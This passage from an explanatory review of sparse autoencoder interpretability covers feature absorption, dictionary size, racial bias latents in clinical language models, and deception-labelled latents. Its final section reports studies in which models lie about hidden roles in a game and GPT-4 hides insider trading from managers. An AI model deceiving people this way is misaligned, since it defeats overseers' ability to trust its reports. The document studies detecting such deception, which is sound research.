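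The calculation lets the child's direction grow longer than 1, which makes the reduction in the penalty larger than it would be in many real SAEs. If both directions must have length 1, the child's latent needs an activation of √2 under full absorption, and absorption still lowers the average penalty, but only from 0.30λ to about 0.27λ. Shi and colleagues raise a more basic limitation, which is that the proof compares SAEs within one family and so doesn't show that the best possible dictionary would absorb.

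In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must satisfy. One consequence is that if one latent is active only when another is, the two must have the same direction. A dictionary with separate latents for all dogs and for labradors violates this condition, because the labrador latent is active only when the dog latent is. Training can remove the conflict by splitting the dog latent into breeds, or by keeping a latent that looks like "dog" but is inactive on labradors. The second outcome, absorption, is therefore a form of splitting in which one of the narrow latents represents the dogs that the others don't cover.

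The theory also predicts that latents will keep splitting as the dictionary grows. If an input activates two latents, a new latent pointing directly at that input can represent it with a smaller penalty. A large enough dictionary could therefore have a latent for every distinct direction in the data. A missing broad latent is weak evidence that the model lacks the broad concept, because the training objective would remove that latent even if the model had the concept.

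Dorrell tested the rule on about 3,700 latents of an SAE for GPT-2 and found no violations among 14 million pairs on web text like the SAE's training data. Violations did appear on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, one latent that represented islands and beaches in web text was active on nested indentation in code. Labels that an auditor assigns using one kind of text may therefore be wrong for another, even if the dictionary stays the same. The theory is also limited because it treats an idealised form of dictionary learning and ignores the particular encoder, and because a dictionary can satisfy its conditions without being optimal.

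### Errors in dictionaries that are too small

A small dictionary leaves less room for splitting but can mix concepts. Shi and colleagues call this hedging. A dictionary with fewer latents than there are concepts can reduce its error by merging concepts that tend to occur together. In the toy data above, ignoring the penalty, the best direction for an SAE with only one latent would be roughly p + 0.24c. That latent would look like "starts with S" but also contain some of "short", so steering with it would push the model slightly towards the word "short".

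Fine distinctions can also vanish because of the penalty. *HiPACE* (2026) considers a family of concepts such as apple, banana and pear under the parent "fruit". If k of them are present, an SAE can keep each one's distinctive part or represent them all by the shared direction. The second option becomes cheaper when λ exceeds

α²k/(k − 1),

where α is the size of each distinctive part. The formula matches a simple count: the shared direction saves k − 1 active latents, worth λ each, but leaves k errors of size α². For two fruits the threshold is 2α², and for many it approaches α². *HiPACE* calls this outcome absorption too, although the broad latent replaces the narrow ones here, whereas in Chanin and colleagues' example the narrow latent takes over from the broad one.

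If the model treats two correlated concepts as one, a latent that merges them describes the model correctly, even if an auditor would have preferred two latents. Merging is an error when the model distinguishes the concepts.

### The latent that misses "short"

Chanin and colleagues used spelling to measure absorption in real language models because the correct answer is always known. They prompted Google's Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of single words and recorded the activations at each word. They then trained a probe for each letter and looked for the SAE latents most similar to that probe. The dictionaries came from Gemma Scope, a public collection, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

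One latent seemed to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its activations that were correct with the share of S words it detected, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not activate on "short", although the model could spell the word and the probe classified it correctly. Another latent, specific to "short", activated instead.

The researchers then tested whether this second latent supplied the missing information about the first letter. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was about five times as active as the main latent. Switching it off sharply reduced the model's preference for the letter S, and no other latent had a comparable effect. When they first removed the part of its direction that matched the probe, switching it off no longer had this effect. The "short" latent therefore contained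 first-letter information that the model used.

To count such cases across hundreds of dictionaries, they followed four steps:

1. Find the latent for a letter. If a second or third latent clearly improves detection, include it as well, so that ordinary splitting doesn't count as absorption. One dictionary, for example, had separate latents for capital and lower-case L.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of these latents are silent.
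3. For each word, estimate which active latent contributes most to the model's answer.
4. Count the word as absorbed if that latent's direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1 point on the model's internal score.

For each letter, the absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words starting with that letter that the probe classifies correctly. The rate was higher in the larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents per word. The highest average rates were about 0.35. Every SAE the researchers tested showed some absorption, including ones they trained on two other language models.

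Sparsity also affected how well the letter latents worked, which an auditor could mistake for an effect of dictionary size. When few latents were active per word, the letter latents gave few false positives but missed many words. As more latents became active, they missed fewer words but gave more false positives. No SAE detected letters as well as the probes did.

The absolute rates are less certain than the trend. The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting the data and did not estimate how often the method counts a word wrongly. They expect the true rate to be higher, because the method does not count cases where several latents share the letter or the main latent is only weakened. The method also fails in later layers, where the model has already moved the letter information away from the word.

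### What the gaps do to an audit

An auditor would label the S latent from the inputs that activate it most. These would all be words that start with S, so the label would look correct. "Short" would never appear, because a list of activations omits inputs on which the latent should have been active but wasn't.

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar gap for gender, a concept that matters more to auditors. They studied a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent responded to "she", "her", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. The larger vocabulary made it harder to see that the model treats Lily as a female name.

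Suppose a hiring model lowers an applicant's score by 3 points if the name is female. An auditor switches off the "female" latent and measures how much the scores rise. If narrower latents have absorbed 35% of the names, the scores for those names don't change and the average rise is 0.65 × 3 = 1.95 points, so the auditor would underestimate the bias. The auditor might also conclude, falsely, that the model treats Lily, an absorbed name, more fairly than Sarah. A smaller dictionary could give the correct answer here, although it might miss other concepts.

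Testing the latent on a labelled list of female names would reveal the gap. But an auditor with such a list could also train a probe directly, so relying on this check loses much of the advantage of not having to name concepts in advance.

### Latents and probes for harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two approaches by training detectors to tell whether a user was asking Gemma 2 9B for something harmful. They trained the detectors on about 4,000 prompts, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks (instructions designed to get around a model's safeguards) that were not in the training data. The tests also included prompts that paired harmful-looking text with a harmless task, such as repeating the text in capitals.

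The ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. The best single SAE latent couldn't separate even the training examples properly. Detectors with roughly 5 to 20 latents did almost perfectly on prompts like those in training but were distinctly worse than the probe on the new ones. The researchers had expected SAEs to do well on the new prompts, because an ordinary probe can use anything in the activations, including accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, whereas a detector restricted to a few meaningful latents might depend only on the differences that matter.

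Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. The SAE's reconstruction had also lost some of the relevant information. On the new prompts, a probe trained on the reconstruction scored 0.048 lower than one trained on the original activations, or 0.039 lower after the extra training. On familiar prompts, it scored about 0.002 lower.

An auditor who looked for one "harmful intent" latent might have concluded that the model barely represents the concept, even though the activations contained nearly all the information needed to detect it. But this experiment varied the number of latents a detector could use, not the size of the dictionary, so it doesn't show that a different size would have worked. Smith and colleagues suggest causes other than dictionary size. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, the SAE may have learned those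 concepts badly or missed some, and its latents may represent accidental cues just as well as relevant ones.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected to judging SAEs by this result. He argued that even a dictionary that decomposed the activations perfectly might not beat an ordinary probe, because detectors based on a few concepts don't necessarily generalise better. In this view, a fairer test would let a person use the labels to decide which latents a detector may rely on. He seems right that an SAE shouldn't automatically be expected to beat a probe, but his argument doesn't explain the information lost in reconstruction, which is a defect of the SAE however one chooses the latents.

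The latents did help the DeepMind team find a fault in its data. A latent that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating the two sets of prompts, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected this before training the final detectors, so the ordinary probe also benefited. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simple methods without SAEs could identify such accidental cues about as well.

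SAEBench, a benchmark of more than 200 dictionaries that Shi and colleagues review, varies dictionary size. Going from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction for every type of SAE and made it easier for a language model to predict from a latent's label when that latent would be active, but it worsened absorption for every type except one. A large dictionary can therefore have better labels on average but less reliable broad concepts. In models trained on board games, however, dictionaries with 8,192 latents recovered the state of the board better than those with 4,096.

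### Training several sizes at once

The exception in SAEBench was the Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann and colleagues named after Russian nesting dolls. It contains several dictionaries, each of which includes all the smaller ones. In their main experiment on Gemma 2 2B, the sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Training minimises the sum of the reconstruction errors,

Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²,

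where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone, while a separate rule limits how many latents are active.

The first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct every input without the rest, which favours broad concepts. Suppose "starts with S" is in this first group and "short" is in a later one. If the "short" latent absorbed the letter, the first group would have nothing to represent the word with. In the toy example, the first group's squared error on such inputs would rise from 1 to 2, so training now penalises this absorption. Two latents within the same group could still absorb from each other.

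Bussmann and colleagues compared this design with BatchTopK, a standard type of SAE that keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of tokens. Both had an average of 40 active latents per token:

| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance of the activations explained | 70% | 72% |

In the model of children's stories, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept a latent that covered female names without gaps, and separate latents for Lily and Sue. An auditor could then use one dictionary to report both the general effect and the exceptions. Training the Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer.

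The researchers also reported that Matryoshka SAEs were better at removing gender from a classifier of professions, but this evidence is weaker. Shi and colleagues describe a later check of the benchmark in which an ideal dictionary, built from the correct answers, scored below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries on this type of test. The reduction in absorption doesn't depend on that score.

Matryoshka training also assumes that a hierarchy exists. Shi and colleagues describe another experiment, on artificial data made of 3,200 unrelated directions. A standard type of SAE recovered 99.9% of the directions, and a Matryoshka SAE recovered 0.03%. Language surely has more hierarchy than random directions, but a neat arrangement of broad and narrow latents may still come from the training method and not from the model. And a latent without gaps isn't necessarily useful for an audit. *Temporal Sparse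 Autoencoders* (2025) searched a dataset about harmlessness for the properties that distinguish the responses people preferred from those they rejected. Its own SAEs, which take account of word order, found concepts relevant to safety, while a Matryoshka SAE seemed to find more concepts unrelated to it.

Later designs try to learn the hierarchy itself. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, argue that two unrelated latents can show the pattern expected of a parent and child, where the child is active only when the parent is. They therefore also add a condition on how parent and child contribute to the reconstruction, and report that their SAEs learn parent-child pairs considerably better than existing ones. The problem remains open for images. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, found that absorption still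 damages the hierarchies that current methods learn, and that it occurs both in the form that silences a latent and in a gradual form.

### Choosing a size for the task

Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size yields a complete list of indivisible concepts, and that the choice of size is subjective. They recommend training dictionaries of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, but their results don't provide a general rule for choosing. When they used the single best latent to detect known properties, such as the language of a text or the sentiment of a review, the best size depended on the dataset. They studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

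The advice is sensible for an audit with a specific question. An auditor who wants to know whether a model treats women differently needs a latent that covers women as completely as possible, while one looking for an unexpected reaction to a single name needs a larger dictionary. The auditor should choose the dictionary size using cases with known answers, such as a list of names, before examining the result of interest. Otherwise the auditor could try different sizes until a bias appeared or disappeared.

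Training dictionaries of several sizes takes a lot of computing power, but an auditor can often use published ones. Gemma Scope contains more than 400, and training them took over 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. For a concept the auditor can already name and illustrate, a probe takes less computing power and is usually more accurate. Smith and colleagues made SAE research a lower priority after their experiments but kept SAEs as a tool for investigating unexplained behaviour. Marks likewise treats them as a sophisticated form of clustering that can be useful without being exhaustive. On that view, an auditor can use an active latent to form a hypothesis and test it by other means, but an inactive latent doesn't rule anything out.

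## Race in clinical models, from broad groups to a single latent

An auditor can often check a clinical model's predictions without looking inside it, because hospitals record what happened to each patient. One simple audit compares predictions with outcomes for each racial group, so its concept vocabulary is the list of groups. Researchers have run such audits with both broad and narrow groups. A language model's concept of race is harder to check, because nobody has a record of what its activations mean. In one study of hospital notes, a latent labelled as African American identity also activated on mentions of prison and cocaine.

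### Risk scores for 4 groups and for 26

American health records often list a patient only as "Asian", whether the patient is Indian or Chinese. *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such broad categories hide differences in how well risk scores perform. It used records of 418,000 visits by 201,000 patients to the emergency department of a Boston hospital, where patients could choose a broad racial category or a more specific one. The study sorted patients into 4 broad groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic/Latino and White) and 26 narrow ones. It counted patients who chose only a broad category as separate narrow groups.

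The researchers tested two existing scoring rules and three models they trained on the hospital's data. One model predicted admission to hospital, one predicted death or transfer to intensive care, and one predicted a return visit within 72 hours. None of the five scores used race as an input. The researchers measured false negatives (patients with the outcome whom the score missed), false positives, AUROC, and a related measure of ranking that also depends on how common the outcome is.

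For the trained models, they compared the standard deviation across the 4 broad groups with the average standard deviation across the narrow groups within each broad group. Variation within broad groups was larger than variation between them for 9 of the 12 combinations of outcome and measure, and in some cases more than twice as large. For all three outcomes, predictions were significantly worse for Brazilian patients, whom the study counted as White, than for White patients overall.

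An audit of "White" patients could hardly have detected this. A broad group's false negative rate is a weighted average of the rates for the narrower groups within it, and Brazilian patients accounted for only 0.6% of White patients' visits. Even if the admission model had missed every Brazilian patient who needed a bed, the rate for White patients would have risen by less than 1 percentage point.

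Small groups vary more by chance, so Movva and colleagues corrected for 312 comparisons when they tested individual groups. They also reduced the broad groups to the average size of the narrow ones, and the variation within broad groups was still larger in the same cases. For most measures and outcomes, group size was not significantly related to model performance, so a lack of training examples is probably not the main cause.

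Some of the differences reflect how common the outcomes are. Brazilian patients needed admission less often than White patients overall, and the model missed more of those who did need it but gave fewer false positives. AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common an outcome is, showed fewer differences. At least one narrow group differed significantly from its broad group on AUROC in 6 of the 12 combinations of outcome and broad group, compared with all 12 for false positives.

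Broad concepts clearly hid a finding here, because the scores, patients and measures stayed the same while the groups became narrower and more numerous. Audits by broad group are still common. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) used data from the same hospital and five racial categories, one of them "other or unknown". False negative rates differed by at most about 3 percentage points between categories, below the study's limit of 10, so the study made no correction. That may be reasonable for the five categories, but the audit cannot rule out larger differences within them.

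### The cost of small groups

Predicting heart disease risk shows both the benefit and the drawback of dividing patients into smaller groups. The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations estimate a person's risk of cardiovascular disease. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (Yan, Bacong and colleagues, 2025) checked them on 361,778 patients in Northern California using the calibration slope, which is 1 if observed risk rises in step with predicted risk and below 1 if the equations overestimate risk.

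| Group | Patients | Calibration slope | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian (all) | 81,424 | 0.84 | 0.78–0.90 |
| Asian Indian | 25,182 | 0.99 | 0.90–1.08 |
| Chinese | 24,313 | 0.73 | 0.67–0.80 |
| Hispanic (all) | 40,897 | 1.02 | 0.94–1.10 |
| Mexican | 19,528 | 1.01 | 0.92–1.10 |
| Puerto Rican | 861 | 0.95 | 0.54–1.36 |

The equations' estimates were nearly right for Asian Indian patients and considerably too high for Chinese patients, but the figure for all Asian patients suggests a moderate overestimate. For Puerto Rican patients, the interval is so wide that the estimates could be much too high or much too low.

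Some studies use a broader category that combines Asian people with Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders. Au, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PREVENT Equation Performance*, reported the two groups separately in Southern California. After adjustment for age and sex, Asian adults had 3.73 cardiovascular events per 1,000 person-years and Pacific Islanders had 5.97. Because the study included 110,855 Asian adults and only 7,716 Pacific Islanders, a combined category would have a rate of about 3.9. An auditor who saw only that rate would conclude that the whole category was low-risk and miss that Pacific Islanders had a higher rate than White adults (5.22).

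The uncertainty in a small group follows from a standard formula. If a score misses a share p of the n patients who have an outcome, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For a rate of 40% among patients with the outcome, the 95% interval is about ±2 percentage points with 3,000 patients and ±18 points with 30. Comparing many small groups increases the effect of chance. If ten groups each had 30 such patients and a true rate of 40%, the largest gap between any two groups would average about 28 points by chance alone, compared with 10 points if there were only two groups. An auditor who reports the largest gap could therefore find more unfairness simply by dividing patients into smaller groups.

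Small groups can also cause problems in training. In *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022) used California census data to predict people's incomes and whether their commute took more than 20 minutes. They trained an ordinary network and five fairness algorithms with Asian people and Pacific Islanders treated as one group, two groups, or more than ten (such as Hmong, Cambodian and Japanese). They evaluated every model by the largest gap in true positive rates among the narrowest groups.

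Training with the narrowest labels did not always give the smallest gap. For travel time, the smallest gap was 0.03, from an algorithm by Kearns and colleagues trained with two groups. Wang and colleagues suggest that models may overfit small groups by fitting noise in a few hundred people's data, or that some groups are similar enough that combining them helps. They recommend choosing the training labels by experiment but evaluating at the finest level possible, with error bars and results for the larger groups as well. This is good advice for an audit, because results for broad groups are more certain and results for narrow groups show where the broad ones might mislead.

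Even the narrowest groups depend on somebody's classification. Movva and colleagues followed census guidelines and counted Brazilian and Portuguese patients as White, a classification some researchers dispute. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Hanna, Denton and colleagues argue that fairness research wrongly treats race as a fixed attribute, when racial categories have a political history and a person's recorded race can change between records. An auditor should therefore report who assigned the categories as well as how many there were.

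### A latent labelled as African American identity

Language models can read a patient's notes directly, which may reveal race without stating it. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, looked for the concept of race inside the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. For each model, they used a published SAE with about 16,000 latents, trained on a middle layer.

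The researchers used hospital discharge notes for patients who described themselves as Black or White, because the samples for other groups were too small. For each note, they recorded each latent's highest activation on any word. They then trained a classifier to predict the patient's race from these values, with a penalty that made it use few latents. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race, so the classifier could not rely on explicit mentions alone.

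In both models, the latent that best predicted whether a patient was Black had a label about African American ethnicity. Used alone, it distinguished Black from White patients with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger. These values are modest, but a latent that responded only to explicit mentions of race could hardly have reached them, because so few notes mentioned race.

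Ahsan and Wallace therefore read the passages on which the latent was most active. Many mentioned that a patient was Black or African American. Others mentioned conditions more common among Black patients, such as premature labour and high blood pressure in pregnancy. But the latent was also strongly active on mentions of incarceration, gunshot wounds, a fight with the police and cocaine use. The researchers found a latent with a similar pattern in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

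An auditor who read only the label would conclude that the model recognises when a note identifies a patient as African American. But the passages suggest that the model represents Black identity together with crime and drugs, which is more troubling.

### Labels written for another kind of text

The SAEs came with labels on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents. Ahsan and Wallace found that several of these labels were wrong or misleading for medical notes. For example, one latent in the smaller model was labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in the notes it was often active on mentions of heart valve replacement.

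The researchers used another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to write new labels. They gave it ten passages from the notes on which a latent was highly active and ten on which the latent was inactive, and had the model describe how the two sets differed. They scored each label by how well it separated new passages on which the latent was active from passages on which it was not.

| Original label, in brief | New label, in brief |
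|---|---|
| Vehicle maintenance and repairs | Medical procedures or replacements, often of valves or other devices |
| Highway development | Access to blood vessels, dialysis or blood flow |
| Goods that need stock management | Scheduling, communication and discharge of patients |

The highway latent was active on the word "bypass", which can mean a road or an operation. The vehicle latent may represent replacing parts in general, in which case both its labels are too narrow. As with Dorrell's latent for islands and beaches, the labels fitted only the kind of text somebody had looked at.

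An auditor who searches thousands of labels for medical terms would skip "vehicle maintenance" and could miss a latent that affects decisions about heart surgery. Relabelling on clinical text fixes this, but it did not reveal the racial associations with prison, violence and cocaine. The new label for the smaller model's latent still mentioned only African American ethnicity, and the larger model's added only "medical conditions". The researchers found the associations by reading the passages themselves.

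The new labels could also be too narrow. One latent in the larger model was labeled as patients who were Russian or spoke Russian, but a manual check showed that it was active on any ethnicity.

### Steering a patient's race

Activity on a word doesn't show that a latent affects the model's judgments. To test this, Ahsan and Wallace gave the models 500 summaries of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The models had to state the patient's race, answer yes or no, and then explain the answer. The researchers increased the activation of the chosen latent, r, by

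z′ᵣ = zᵣ + αz_max,

where z_max is the largest activation of any latent on that input and α sets the strength. They then converted the altered list of latents back into activations and let the model continue. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with latents for "white".

| Model | Latent | Change in the share of "yes" answers | Answers that stated the intended race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Black | +0.51 | 100% |
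| Gemma 2 2B | White | −0.01 | 80% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Black | +0.80 | 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | White | +0.09 | 100% |

A change of 0.51 means the share of patients the model classified as at risk rose by 51 percentage points. The Black latent has a strong effect, but the researchers used 100 other summaries to choose an α that gave a high rate of "yes" answers while the text still read naturally. The figures therefore show how much the latent can change the model's answers, not how much a patient's race ordinarily changes them.

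The label also affects how to interpret this result. If the latent represents violence and prison as well as Black identity, increasing it adds all of these to the patient's description, whereas Ahsan and Wallace describe the experiment as changing only the patient's race. The model might then predict belligerence because it associates Black people with violence, or because the intervention introduced violence directly. In the larger model, the share of "yes" answers rose by 80 points, but only 78% of answers described the patient as Black, so at least a few answers must have changed without mentioning that race. Changing only the stated race in the summaries would help separate the two explanations. Either would be concerning, because the model uses a single direction for a racial identity and a set of stigmatising ideas.

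The comparison with the "white" latents is also imperfect. The ones found in the middle layers were active on any use of the word, including "white blood cell", so the researchers used latents from later layers. This change could partly explain the small effect, although most answers did describe the patient as white.

None of the models' explanations mentioned race as a reason for the answer. In one example, the smaller model changed its answer from "no" to "yes" after steering and cited the patient's stress, anxiety and medication. An auditor who relied on the explanations would have found no sign of racial bias. But the models answered before explaining, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would also omit race when reasoning step by step before answering.

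### Removing the latent

If a latent causes bias, setting it to zero might reduce the bias. Ahsan and Wallace first tested this on conditions for which the Black latent was strongly active. They asked the models to invent 500 short patient descriptions for each condition, and compared removing the latent with adding an instruction to avoid stereotypes.

| Condition | Model | Black patients, unchanged model | With the instruction | With the latent removed |
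|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Removing the latent worked better than the instruction in all three cases. But this test measures how often the model mentions a race, and a race latent could easily control that without much influence on medical judgments.

The more realistic tasks used medical judgments. In one, the models read real summaries, to which the researchers had added the patient's race, and judged whether the patient was at risk of one of the same conditions. In another, the models decided whether to offer pain medication in cases where every patient should have received it. The researchers took the model's internal score for "yes" minus its score for "no", and measured how much higher this difference was for the Black version of a case than for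 the white version. If the model gave a white patient a 50% chance of "yes", a gap of +0.15 would mean 54% for an otherwise identical Black patient, and +0.51 would mean 62%.

| Task | Model | Gap before removal | Effect of removing race latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | +0.15 | None |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | +0.18 | 0.03 smaller |
| Pain medication | 2B | +0.17 | None |
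| Uterine fibroids | 9B | +0.51 | 0.05 smaller |
| Pain medication | 9B | −0.20 | None |

All five gaps were statistically significant. The smaller model favoured Black patients for pain medication, while the larger one favoured white patients. The researchers used the clinical labels to find latents about race or ethnicity, then removed seven from the smaller model and nine from the larger, more than before. This still had little effect, and removing race latents from five layers at once was no better. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five tasks, but for cocaine abuse it overcorrected, making the model more likely to answer "yes" for white patients.

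Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be concentrated in a few latents for simple tasks but mixed with clinical concepts in realistic tasks. Removing those clinical concepts too could damage the model's medical judgments. Their label search may also have missed latents that carry racial information but have medical labels. In either case, an auditor who removed every latent with a racial label and found almost no change could wrongly conclude that race did not affect the decision.

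The study varied the labels and the kind of text used to write them, but every dictionary had about 16,000 latents, so it is stronger evidence about the wording of concepts than about their granularity. In a larger dictionary, feature splitting might have produced separate latents for Black identity, prison and cocaine, which would have made the steering result easier to interpret. But it might also have spread the association over so many latents that nobody noticed it.

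### A race direction without a race latent

A study of mortgage decisions shows that a dictionary of this size can also lack a recognisable race latent. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the applicant had a typically Black or White name. The model approved 27.1% of applications with Black names and 27.3% of those with White names, so an audit of its decisions would have found no bias.

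The researchers then averaged the differences in activations between the paired applications to get a race direction. Adding a large multiple of it at some middle layers reversed nearly all of the 32 approvals they tested for applicants with White names. Directions computed from pairs of names within one racial group had much less effect, which suggests that race mattered and not just the change of name. Steering in the opposite direction turned far fewer refusals into approvals for applicants with Black names.

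Tripathy and Buckmann also searched SAEs with about 16,000 latents at four layers. They ranked the latents by how strongly their activity depended on the race suggested by the applicant's name, after accounting for income, credit score and other details. None of the top-ranked latents had a recognisable connection to race. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that the model may spread race across many latents, or that the dictionaries may be too small to represent it. Repeating the search with larger dictionaries for the same activations would test the second explanation. The applications also suggested race only through names, whereas some of the hospital notes stated it, so a latent for explicit mentions of race would have had little to respond to.

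## Latents labelled "deception" in models that lie to win a game

In the study of hospital notes, some labels were misleading because they described a different kind of text. Labels about deception have another problem because the word can refer to a topic or an act. A news report on fraud is about deception but may be truthful. A player who falsely says "I'm on your team" is deceiving someone without mentioning deception. An auditor who wants to catch a model lying needs a latent for the act, but topic and act are hard to distinguish with the usual way of labelling latents.

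### How a latent gets its label

Dictionaries contain too many latents for people to label by hand, so researchers use a language model to label them. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe the usual procedure in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. Researchers run a large collection of text through the model under study and record how active each latent is. For each latent, they then give a second model, the explainer, a few of the passages that activated it most and ask for a short description. Many of the labels on Neuronpedia come from this procedure.

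If the passages are about betrayal, the explainer will probably write something like "deception and betrayal", whether the latent responds to stories of betrayal, the word "betray" or false statements. The passages may not show whether their writers were lying, and a lie can use the same words as a truthful statement. For example, "I am a Liberal" is a lie only if the speaker isn't one. A latent for lying would have to depend on what the model has read about its own role, which a short passage can easily leave out.

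*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found a similar problem with latents that seemed to detect reasoning. The study inserted a few of the words that most activated these latents into text without reasoning, and between 45% and 90% of the latents became significantly more active, depending on the model, layer and dataset. An auditor could test a deception latent in the same way, by adding words like "betrayed" to an honest statement.

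Some labels are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors" that detected references to Italy with an AUROC of 0.989.

A label that correctly describes what activates a latent may not describe how the latent affects the output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplified latents in Gemma 2 and had a judge model pick which of three sets of texts matched a latent's label. With labels based on activating passages, the judge was right about 49% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Labels based on the words a latent makes more likely raised this to about 56%. One latent was active on passages about business and competition, but amplifying it made the model write about war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

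### A game that rewards lying

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tests deception labels on lies that are easy to verify. It adapts the party game Secret Hitler, in which players have hidden roles. The model reads a prewritten record of five rounds and learns that it is the Fascist Leader, whose side wins if the other players elect it president. In the sixth round it is a candidate, and two players ask it directly whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them.

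All 38 models lied at least once. So did all six models that played a version with snails and slugs, which suggests the political theme wasn't necessary for lying. But "at least once" is a weak standard because the number of games per model ranged from 2 to 30. A model that lies in 10% of games has a 96% chance of lying at least once in 30 games, but a 19% chance in two. Most of the reported rates were much higher than 10%. A group of models that included Llama 3.3 70B lied in 90% to 100% of games, and the lowest rate was 20%, for Grok 3 (2 of 10 games).

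The prompt also told the models to play "ruthlessly to win", so, as DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge, the results can't support any claim about spontaneous lying. This limitation matters less for a test of deception latents, which only requires that the lies be clear.

### Silent latents and failed steering

For Gemma 2, the researchers searched a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for labels with words such as "deception" and "falsehood". They then checked which matching latents were active when the model lied. Four were inactive in most examples: "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts". Only a latent labelled "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active.

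This is good evidence that an auditor can't rely on those four latents to detect lies. The dictionary may still have a latent for lying, because the researchers searched only by label, and such a latent might have a label about elections or speeches. A broad deception latent could also fail to activate in some cases of deception because of absorption.

The result also does not show that the secrecy latent detects lies. The game's instructions state that roles are secret, so the latent might be just as active when an honest player speaks. DeLeeuw and colleagues do not report comparing its activity between honest and lying players.

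The difference between topic and act doesn't fully explain the inactive latents either. The full instructions mention lying and deception several times, so a latent for the topic should have been active while the model read them. The researchers may have looked only at the model's speech, or the shortened prompt they prepared for Gemma may have contained fewer of these words. Or the latents may cover only narrower topics, such as false claims in the news.

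The next test used Llama 3.3 70B, the snail and slug version of the game, and a dictionary from the company Goodfire. The researchers selected more than 100 latents related to deception, identity and concealment and turned them down to −1 or up to +1, the ends of Goodfire's scale. The model, secretly the leader of the slugs, kept claiming to be a snail. It lied whether a latent labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was turned fully down or fully up. Turning down a latent about bananas, however, stopped the model from mentioning them.

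Turning a latent up could hardly have revealed an effect in this game, because the model already lied almost every time. An appendix also lists three exceptions to the negative result:

- Turning three latents down fully at the same time occasionally prevented the lie, but the text became largely incoherent.
- Turning up "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty admissions that read like public apologies.
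- Turning up "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie in response to prompts that it otherwise answered honestly.

In the last exception, a deception-labelled latent had a causal effect, although its label describes the victims rather than the liar. The study does not report how many times the researchers repeated each setting, so any of the three exceptions could be partly due to chance.

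### Separating trades from refusals

In the second part of the study, DeLeeuw and colleagues ignored the deception labels and looked at all the latents together. They built 149 prompts from phrases in an earlier experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, in which GPT-4 acted as a stock trader, used inside information and hid this from its managers. They sorted the responses of a compressed 70B Llama model into trades the model carried out, trades it only identified, and refusals. Most responses were in the refusal category, which also included any that fit neither of the other two.

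They then plotted the latents' activity in two dimensions, using dictionaries of about 65,000 latents for an 8B and a 70B Llama model. Trades and refusals formed separate clusters in both plots. To find out which latents differed most, they ranked them by

|average activity for trades − average activity for refusals|.

The top latents in the 8B model had the labels "Quantity fields in structured data", "Securities market regulation", "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns".

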